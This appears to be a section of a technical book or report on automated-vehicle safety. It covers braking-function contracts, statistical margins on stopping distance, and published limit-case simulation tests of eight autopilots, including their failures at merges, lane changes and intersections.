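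With tolerances of 5 cm and 0.8 m/s, the share of stretches that met all conditions and reached the waypoint fell to 63.9 per cent in the simple simulator and 43.7 per cent in AWSIM. Ishii concludes that Autoware's accuracy is about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. Seven tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM have no recordings because planning or control failed.

The study did not verify collision avoidance or use a real car, and the script checked the recordings only after each run. None of the monitored conditions compares the car's change of speed with the commanded acceleration, which is the most important comparison for B and C.

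### A contract for the brakes and the drive

The proofs of Bozga and Sifakis apply to the car only if the road, slope, load and state of the brakes stay within the operational design domain, as both parts of the contract require.

*Braking.* If the controller commands full braking at speed v, every control period satisfies the one-step condition,

Δd + B(v⁺) ≤ B(v),

until the car stops. It then stays at rest.

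When the controller commands a speed change Δv that the speed-control function C returned with a distance Δd, the car must end the period at a speed of at most v + Δv, having travelled at most Δd. At junctions the car must also reach a stated minimum speed and distance, because the controller relies on the car clearing the junction in the predicted time.

The braking part is the claim that the car conforms to the model over one period. The model can output any pair of distance and speed that satisfies the inequality, and the car conforms if it produces only such pairs.

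To check braking, testers would need full stops from speeds across the whole range, with speed and distance recorded in every control period. They would also need stops in which the driver system goes straight from full acceleration to full braking, or releases the brakes halfway and applies them again, because the brake's delay may differ from its delay in steady driving. To check speed control, they would need to test a range of commands from each starting speed, including downhill runs to see whether the car gains too much speed and uphill runs with a full load to see whether it is too slow at a junction.

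The test conditions should include the lowest grip, the steepest descent and the heaviest load in the domain. If worsening any one of these never shortens a stop, testers can combine the worst values and skip the milder ones. Brakes need separate tests hot and cold, because hot discs can fade and cold ones may be wet or corroded. On an electric car, tests with a full battery and with a cold one would show whether the friction brakes make up for weaker regenerative braking.

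### Adding a margin to B

Suppose engineers expect a car to brake at 6 m/s² on wet roads, which gives B(v) = v²/12. They make 59 stops, choosing the speed, road and conditions at random from within the domain. They measure each stopping distance from the moment the brakes grip, and a separate term r·v covers the distance travelled during the delay before that. The table gives the longest stop from each of five speeds. All figures are invented.

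| Starting speed (m/s) | Expected distance (m) | Measured distance (m) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 9.1 | 1.09 |
| 15 | 18.8 | 20.0 | 1.07 |
| 20 | 33.3 | 36.4 | 1.09 |
| 25 | 52.1 | 58.3 | 1.12 |
| 30 | 75.0 | 80.3 | 1.07 |

The engineers can multiply B by the largest ratio, 1.12. The new function is zero at rest, increasing and additive, and it gives 84 m from 30 m/s. Adding the largest excess, 6.2 m, would instead make B(0) equal 6.2 m, so a stationary car would need that much free road to satisfy B(v) ≤ F.

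The new function covers every measured stop but may still violate the contract. Suppose the discs were wet at the start of a stop from 25 m/s, so the car braked at only 4.5 m/s² until it slowed to 20 m/s, and at 6 m/s² after that. The two parts took 25.0 m and 33.3 m, which add up to the measured 58.3 m. But at 20 m/s the new function requires 37.3 m, and only 33.3 m are left. The invariant therefore fails by 4 m during the stop, even though the car stops within the bound.

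The engineers therefore have to compare distances within each stop, using the ratio

Δd / (B(v) − B(v⁺))

for every control period. In the first part of this stop, the ratio is 25.0/(52.1 − 33.3), or 1.33. If no period in any of the 59 stops has a higher ratio, the corrected function is 1.33 · v²/12 = v²/9, which corresponds to braking at 4.5 m/s². From 30 m/s it gives 100 m, a third more than the original estimate. A function that also took account of how wet the discs were could be shorter, in the same way as B(v, r) for the brake with a delay.

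The speed measurement needs its own margin. Because B grows with the square of the speed, a reading 2 per cent too low makes the calculated distance about 4 per cent too short.

### Proven and statistical bounds

The corrected B is a statistical bound. The engineers adjusted a single number, so the confidence that at least a share 1 − ε of future stops will meet the contract is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

For 59 stops and ε = 0.05, the confidence is 95 per cent, but as many as one stop in 20 may still break the contract. To reduce that to one in 100,000 with the same confidence, the engineers would need about 300,000 stops, none with a higher ratio.

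The result also applies only to stops that resemble the sample, so summer tests of one car do not cover winter or the rest of the fleet. Lützow and colleagues point out that if testers design the cases instead of sampling them from normal operation, the guarantee holds for the designed mix. Deliberately difficult tests are still useful, but the argument that they cover milder conditions then rests on physics, not on the formula. The same is true of the argument for an extra safety factor, like those tried on EDGAR.

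A proven bound has no exceptions as long as its premises hold. For example, the slip model gives a proven bound of 73 m for a wet-road stop from 100 km/h, not counting the delay. This bound assumes, among other things, a peak friction of at least 0.54, a value that comes from measurements. A statistical bound on B limits how often a car breaks the contract that the traffic theorem assumes. Not every breach leads to a collision, because the car may have had more free road than it needed.

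A monitor can detect breaches during a journey. Suppose B(v) = v²/9, the period is 0.2 s, and a car braking fully from 25 m/s slows at only 3 m/s². In one period it travels 4.9 m and slows to 24.4 m/s, so Δd + B(v⁺) is 71.1 m, which exceeds the B(25) limit of 69.4 m. The controller can then switch to a longer braking function for the rest of the journey, but if only 69.4 m was free when braking began, the car will still hit the obstacle at about 52 km/h.

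The monitor can check speed control in nearly every period of normal driving, but it can check B only when the car brakes hard. A gentle stop at 2 m/s² shows that the road has enough grip for 2 m/s², but not whether 4.5 m/s² is available. The occasional test braking that Koopman and colleagues suggest would therefore have to reach 4.5 m/s² to confirm this B, with passengers on board and traffic behind.

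## What braking and acceleration tests of eight autopilots found

A braking function also helps a tester decide whether a crash was the autopilot's fault. If a car needs 50 m to stop and the test places an obstacle 20 m ahead, the crash is not evidence of a software fault. Many test programs create such situations. Li and colleagues cite a manual analysis of AV-Fuzzer, which generates dangerous traffic for simulated cars. The analysis attributed 151 of 192 accidents to the other, scripted vehicles.

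Changwen Li, Joseph Sifakis, Rongjie Yan and Jian Zhang design tests based on what the car can do, making them as hard as possible but still feasible. In 2024, Li and colleagues applied the method to four modular autopilots, which have separate stages for planning and control. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) applied it to four learned autopilots, in which a neural network turns sensor data into a planned path or directly into commands. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li and colleagues, 2025) combined the results and examined how much passing a test proves.

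### The hardest test a car can still pass

In each test, a car travelling at speed ve is xe metres from the point where its route meets another. A second vehicle, which usually has priority, approaches the same point from xa metres away. A third vehicle is stopped on the car's route, xf metres beyond the point. The car can either stop before the point or accelerate and go first.

Which of these is feasible depends on the braking function B and two further functions:

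- TA(x, v) is the time the car needs to cover x metres while accelerating from speed v.
- VA(x, v) is the speed it has reached after those x metres.

VA is the inverse of the accelerating function A, since A(v, VA(x, v)) = x.

The car can stop in time if B(ve) ≤ xe. To go first, it has to reach the point before the approaching vehicle and then be able to stop behind the stationary one. If the approaching vehicle travels at the speed limit vl, the conditions are

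TA(xe, ve) ≤ xa/vl  and  B(VA(xe, ve)) ≤ xf.

These assumptions are the worst case within the traffic rules. If the approaching vehicle is slower or the vehicle ahead is moving, every manoeuvre that was safe before is still safe. For a given starting position and speed, the hardest test that the car can pass by going first therefore has

xa = vl · TA(xe, ve)  and  xf = B(VA(xe, ve)).

This 2025 version only ensures that the car arrives first. At a merge, the other vehicle must then be able to brake behind it, so the 2024 version adds B(vl) to xa. At an intersection, the car must also clear the crossing, so the 2024 version adds the length of the crossing to the distance in TA and VA.

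In one example, Apollo, an open-source autopilot, is merging onto a road with a limit of 80 km/h (22.2 m/s). It starts at 15 m/s, 31.7 m before the merge, which is its stopping distance. If it accelerates, it reaches the merge after about 2.0 seconds at about 17.4 m/s. The approaching vehicle covers 43.8 m in that time and needs another 59.5 m to stop, so it must start at least 103.3 m from the merge. Apollo needs 40.1 m to stop from its new speed, so the stationary vehicle must be at least that far beyond the merge.

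A test can also be too easy. If Apollo ignored the other traffic and held 15 m/s, it would reach the merge after 2.1 seconds, and the approaching vehicle would need to start 106.5 m away for the merge to be safe. Beyond that distance, even a car that never reacts to the approaching vehicle would merge safely, so we learn little from a pass. In this example, the car has to accelerate to go first only when the distance is between 103.3 and 106.5 m, and randomly chosen distances would rarely fall in that 3 m range.

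### Eight autopilots in simulation

Four of the eight autopilots were modular, namely Apollo, Autoware and the ones built into the simulators Carla and LGSVL. The other four were learned, namely InterFuser, MILE, Transfuser and LMDrive, which uses a language model that also accepts images. The tests put each autopilot through merges, lane changes, intersections with a yield sign and intersections with traffic lights.

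In most tests, the car started at the last point from which it could stop, so xe = B(ve). Li and colleagues then varied xa and xf, and added tests wherever the car switched from waiting to going. The modular autopilots started at up to 20 m/s. The learned ones started at rest or at 4 m/s, because their top speeds were 4.0 to 6.5 m/s.

Li and colleagues calculated the three functions for Apollo, Autoware and LGSVL from these autopilots' explicit formulas for how fast they accelerate and brake. For Carla and the learned autopilots, they measured the functions. To find B(v), they placed an obstacle in front of a car travelling at v and moved it further away on each run until the car stopped without hitting it. To find TA and VA, they let the car accelerate on a clear road.

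Apollo needs 6.1 m to stop from 5 m/s and 50.0 m from 20 m/s. Autoware needs 4.8 m and 49.8 m from the same speeds. InterFuser and LMDrive stop from 5 m/s in 2.3 m. The traffic proof of Bozga and Sifakis requires a strictly increasing braking function, but MILE needs 2.4 m to stop from both 4 m/s and 5 m/s, so its function does not meet this requirement to the precision reported.

The measurement assumes that a car which stops safely for an obstacle at one distance also stops for every obstacle further away. Some of the autopilots were not that consistent in traffic.

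### Failures near the limit

The most common failure was an unsafe switch from waiting to going. The next table gives the share of tests in each situation that had this failure. In some situations, an autopilot failed from a given starting state regardless of the distances to the other vehicles, and for these the table instead gives the number of such starting states.

| Autopilot | Merge | Lane change | Yield sign | Traffic lights |
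|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 0.8% | 29.4% | 55.4% | 27.9% |
| Autoware | 18.0% | never went, 4 of 4 | 61.2% | 16.7% |
| Carla | 9.0% | 17.5%, and never went in 2 of 4 | 47.5% | never went, 2 of 4 |
| LGSVL | 31.5% | 10.5% | 58.1% | always unsafe, 4 of 4 |
| InterFuser | 5.1% | 12.5% | 65.5% | 6.7% |
| MILE | 9.5% | never went, 2 of 2 | 60.3% | 16.0% |
| Transfuser | 6.8% | never went, 2 of 2 | 71.5% | never went, 2 of 2 |
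| LMDrive | 2.5% | never went, 2 of 2 | always unsafe, 2 of 2 | always unsafe, 2 of 2 |

The paper's text on LMDrive differs from its table. The text describes some of the failures at intersections as wrong turns, counts only one unsafe starting state at the yield sign, and does not list LMDrive among the cars that never change lanes.

These percentages are not accident rates, because Li and colleagues concentrated the tests around the limit, where failures are most likely, and counted violations as well as collisions. At an intersection, for instance, the car fails if it stops inside the crossing or two vehicles are there at once.

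Apollo's behaviour at the yield sign explains how a cautious autopilot can have such a high failure rate. From rest, it needs about 5.4 seconds to clear the 24 m crossing, and a vehicle at 80 km/h covers 120 m in that time. Apollo went first only when the approaching vehicle was more than 240 m away. But while waiting, it often crept into the crossing and stopped there or moved slowly, which broke the rules.

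At traffic lights, Apollo made the opposite mistake. In every test where the car was at rest as the light turned yellow, it set off even though it could not clear the crossing in time. The yellow lasted three seconds, followed by two seconds of red in all directions.

### Passing a hard test and failing an easier one

Testing at the limit is efficient only if the autopilot is rational, meaning that if it passes a hard test, it will pass every easier one. For example, a car that merges safely when the approaching vehicle is 100 m away should also merge safely at 150 m, so one test at the limit would cover all longer distances.

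Five of the eight autopilots were not rational by this measure. Apollo failed 3.9 per cent of the lane-change tests after passing harder ones. All four learned autopilots had such failures in at least one situation, at rates of 1.7 to 7.3 per cent. Li and colleagues consider these failures more dangerous than failures at the limit because they can occur in ordinary situations, where nobody would look for them.

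Apollo was also irrationally cautious in 12.7 per cent of the merging tests. In the example with a starting speed of 15 m/s, it merged first when the approaching vehicle started 65 to 80 m away, waited at most distances from 85 to 155 m, and merged first again from 160 m. Apollo always stopped at the edge of the main road, so the outcome depended on the approaching vehicle, which also had an autopilot. From further away, that vehicle had time to move sideways within its lane and drive past, but from closer in it did not, so it stopped and let Apollo go.

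In another merge, Apollo started from rest with the approaching vehicle 90 m away. It merged safely when a stationary vehicle was 5 to 30 m ahead. When the road ahead was free for 90 m or more, Apollo set off just as the approaching vehicle reached the merge, and drove into its side. Apollo waited when the approaching vehicle started 85 m away and merged safely when it started 95 m away, so tests at more widely spaced distances could have missed the crash.

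The learned autopilots also behaved inconsistently when nothing relevant had changed. The simulator can produce slightly different sensor data for the same situation, so Li and colleagues ran each test five times. In one merge from rest, InterFuser merged safely twice, waited once and collided twice. LMDrive merged in front of a vehicle 35 m away but waited when a second vehicle followed at 45 m, which should have made no difference.

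### Restarting a manoeuvre

A tester would also like one test to cover every moment of the manoeuvre. This works if the autopilot is determinate, so that restarting a manoeuvre partway through changes nothing. For acceleration, this requires

VA(x₁ + x₂, v) = VA(x₂, VA(x₁, v)).

Accelerating for x₁ metres and then, from the speed reached, for another x₂ metres must lead to the same speed as accelerating for x₁ + x₂ metres at once. Similarly, braking distances must be additive. A constant rate of acceleration or braking meets these conditions.

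All the autopilots except LGSVL failed the condition for braking, and all eight failed it for acceleration. Apollo needed 26.0 m more to stop from 27.5 m/s when it began braking at that speed than when it was already slowing from 30 m/s. For Autoware, the difference was 22.1 m.

Li and colleagues explain that this happens because the braking rate depends on how long the car has been braking as well as on its speed. Apollo's deceleration starts at zero, rises by 4 m/s² every second to a maximum of 6 m/s², and eases off before the car stops. A car slowing from 30 m/s passes 27.5 m/s after 1.1 seconds, when it is already braking at 4.5 m/s², and stops after another 67 m. A car that begins to brake at 27.5 m/s must build up its deceleration from zero and needs 85 m. By this calculation, the gradual build-up accounts for about 19 of the 26 m. Li and colleagues do not explain the rest.

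If Apollo's software treated the rest of the stop as a new manoeuvre, the car would need 19 m more than it had available to stop, and would reach the obstacle at about 51 km/h.

One can convert each difference into a delay by assuming that the restarted car held its speed for a while and then continued to brake as before. The delay would be 26.0/27.5, or about 0.95 s, for Apollo and 22.1/27.5, or about 0.80 s, for Autoware. These delays are illustrative, and nobody measured them. The table applies the same conversion to the comparisons that Li and colleagues made at a lower speed in 2024.

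| Autopilot | Speeds compared | Extra distance after a restart (m) | Equivalent delay (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Restart at 27.5 m/s, after slowing from 30 | 26.0 | 0.95 |
| Autoware | Restart at 27.5 m/s, after slowing from 30 | 22.1 | 0.80 |
| Apollo | Restart at 15 m/s, after slowing from 20 | 11.3 | 0.75 |
| Autoware | Restart at 15 m/s, after slowing from 20 | 6.2 | 0.41 |
| Carla | Restart at 15 m/s, after slowing from 20 | 2.0 | 0.13 |

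The earlier example of a car with slow brakes assumed a delay of 0.5 s, so the problem it illustrated is realistic for Apollo and Autoware. But the equivalent delay differs between the two speeds, so adding one fixed delay to the braking function would not describe either autopilot well. A function of speed and current deceleration, like the one in *Vision Zero*, better fits a gradual build-up of deceleration.

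Acceleration has the same problem. In the published table for Apollo, a car that starts from rest reaches 10.5 m/s after 30 m and 15.0 m/s after 60 m, taking 2.2 seconds to cover the second 30 m. Interpolation in the same table shows that a car that begins to accelerate at 10.5 m/s takes about 2.5 seconds to cover 30 m and reaches only 14.0 m/s. In the extra 0.3 seconds, a vehicle approaching at 80 km/h comes about 7 m closer.

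### A restart that ends in a collision

Li and colleagues found a case in which such a difference caused a crash. Carla's autopilot was 11.05 m from an intersection with a yield sign, travelling at 5.0 m/s. The approaching vehicle was 27.6 m away, and a stationary vehicle stood 12.6 m beyond the conflict point. The car accelerated, cleared the crossing and stopped in time, so it passed one of the hardest feasible tests.

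After the first 2.7 m of this run, the car was travelling at 6.3 m/s and the approaching vehicle was 20.75 m away. Li and colleagues then started a new test from exactly these values. The car accelerated more gently than before, and the two vehicles collided in the crossing.

The distances imply that the approaching vehicle was travelling at roughly 50 km/h and would arrive in about 1.5 seconds. At a constant 6.3 m/s, the car would have needed 1.3 seconds just to reach the crossing, so it had no time to spare.

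The first run therefore proves that a safe manoeuvre exists from the intermediate state, but not that the autopilot will choose that manoeuvre when it starts there. Li and colleagues write that without determinacy, even a simple requirement such as stopping before an obstacle may need an infinite number of tests.

If a car accelerates more slowly after each new decision, the Bozga and Sifakis controller also predicts that the car will clear a junction sooner than it does.

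### What the measured functions describe

Like the earlier car with slow brakes, Apollo and Autoware need a braking function that depends on more than speed. Apollo's B(15) of 31.7 m applies when the car starts braking at 15 m/s. If it starts braking at 20 m/s with exactly 50.0 m free, it has only 20.4 m left when it slows to 15 m/s. That is less than B(15), so the invariant fails.

An autopilot can fail this comparison without being badly designed. The comparison sets only the car's position and speed, so any autopilot that builds up its braking smoothly for passenger comfort will fail. Some of the autopilots might pass if the comparison also set the current deceleration.

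The functions also differ from the contract for the brakes and drive that Bozga and Sifakis assume. The obstacle test measures the autopilot and the simulated car together, including the software's reaction time and how hard it applies the brakes. The functions for Apollo and Autoware come from the software's limits and don't model tyres or brake hydraulics. Apollo's maximum deceleration of 6 m/s² is below the 6.43 m/s² that UN brake approval requires, so a real car could brake harder than Apollo commands.

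A real car could therefore fulfil its contract even if its autopilot is not determinate. It could also have further delays that these simulations did not include. The results show that any test meant to support a function such as B must include the planning software, but they do not give the value of B for a real car.

Comparing the modular autopilots with the learned ones would be unfair because Apollo and Autoware received the exact positions of other vehicles from the simulator, whereas the learned autopilots had to work from simulated camera images and, except for MILE, laser scans. Li and colleagues changed Autoware's scheduling and switched off Apollo's multithreading to make their runs repeatable, so the normal versions may be less consistent than the tests suggest. They also point out that the learned autopilots drove slowly, so defects that appear only at higher speeds may have gone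 unnoticed.

### Building autopilots that are easier to test

Li and colleagues recommend designing autopilots to be rational and determinate from the start. For determinacy, they propose that the software compute each manoeuvre one step at a time with a transition function,

next state = π(current state, surroundings).

Restarting the manoeuvre changes nothing because π does not depend on when the manoeuvre began. The speed-control function C already works this way. Smooth braking is still possible if the state includes the current deceleration. The real car's state must then match the state the software uses, including any delay in the brakes.

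An autopilot with both properties would need far fewer tests. Determinacy lets the tester start every manoeuvre from the greatest distance at which the autopilot would begin it, because a pass also covers the states along the way. Rationality lets the tester check only the shortest feasible values of xa and xf.

Testers can divide the remaining variable, starting speed, into intervals if starting faster never makes the car arrive later or finish at a lower speed. In each interval, the lowest starting speed determines how far away the approaching vehicle must be, and the highest determines how much road the car needs ahead.

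If Apollo is 40 m before the merge and travelling at between 10 and 15 m/s, the tests must cover that whole range of speeds. From 10 m/s, it reaches the merge in 3.2 seconds, so the approaching vehicle must be at least 131 m away. From 15 m/s, it arrives at 18.3 m/s and needs about 43 m to stop. With these two distances, Apollo can safely go first from any speed in the interval. However, the tests miss some feasible cases. From 15 m/s, for example, an approaching vehicle 113 m away would be far enough. Narrower intervals miss fewer of these cases.

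Li and colleagues have not tested an autopilot rebuilt in this way. They say rationality seems at least theoretically possible with traditional design methods, but find it hard to imagine how anyone could guarantee it for an end-to-end learned system. Sifakis (2026) sees growing interest in returning from such systems to modular designs, in which engineers can examine perception, decision-making and planning separately.

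Determinacy makes test results more informative but does not ensure safe driving. LGSVL's autopilot, the only one with determinate braking, failed at traffic lights from all four starting states.
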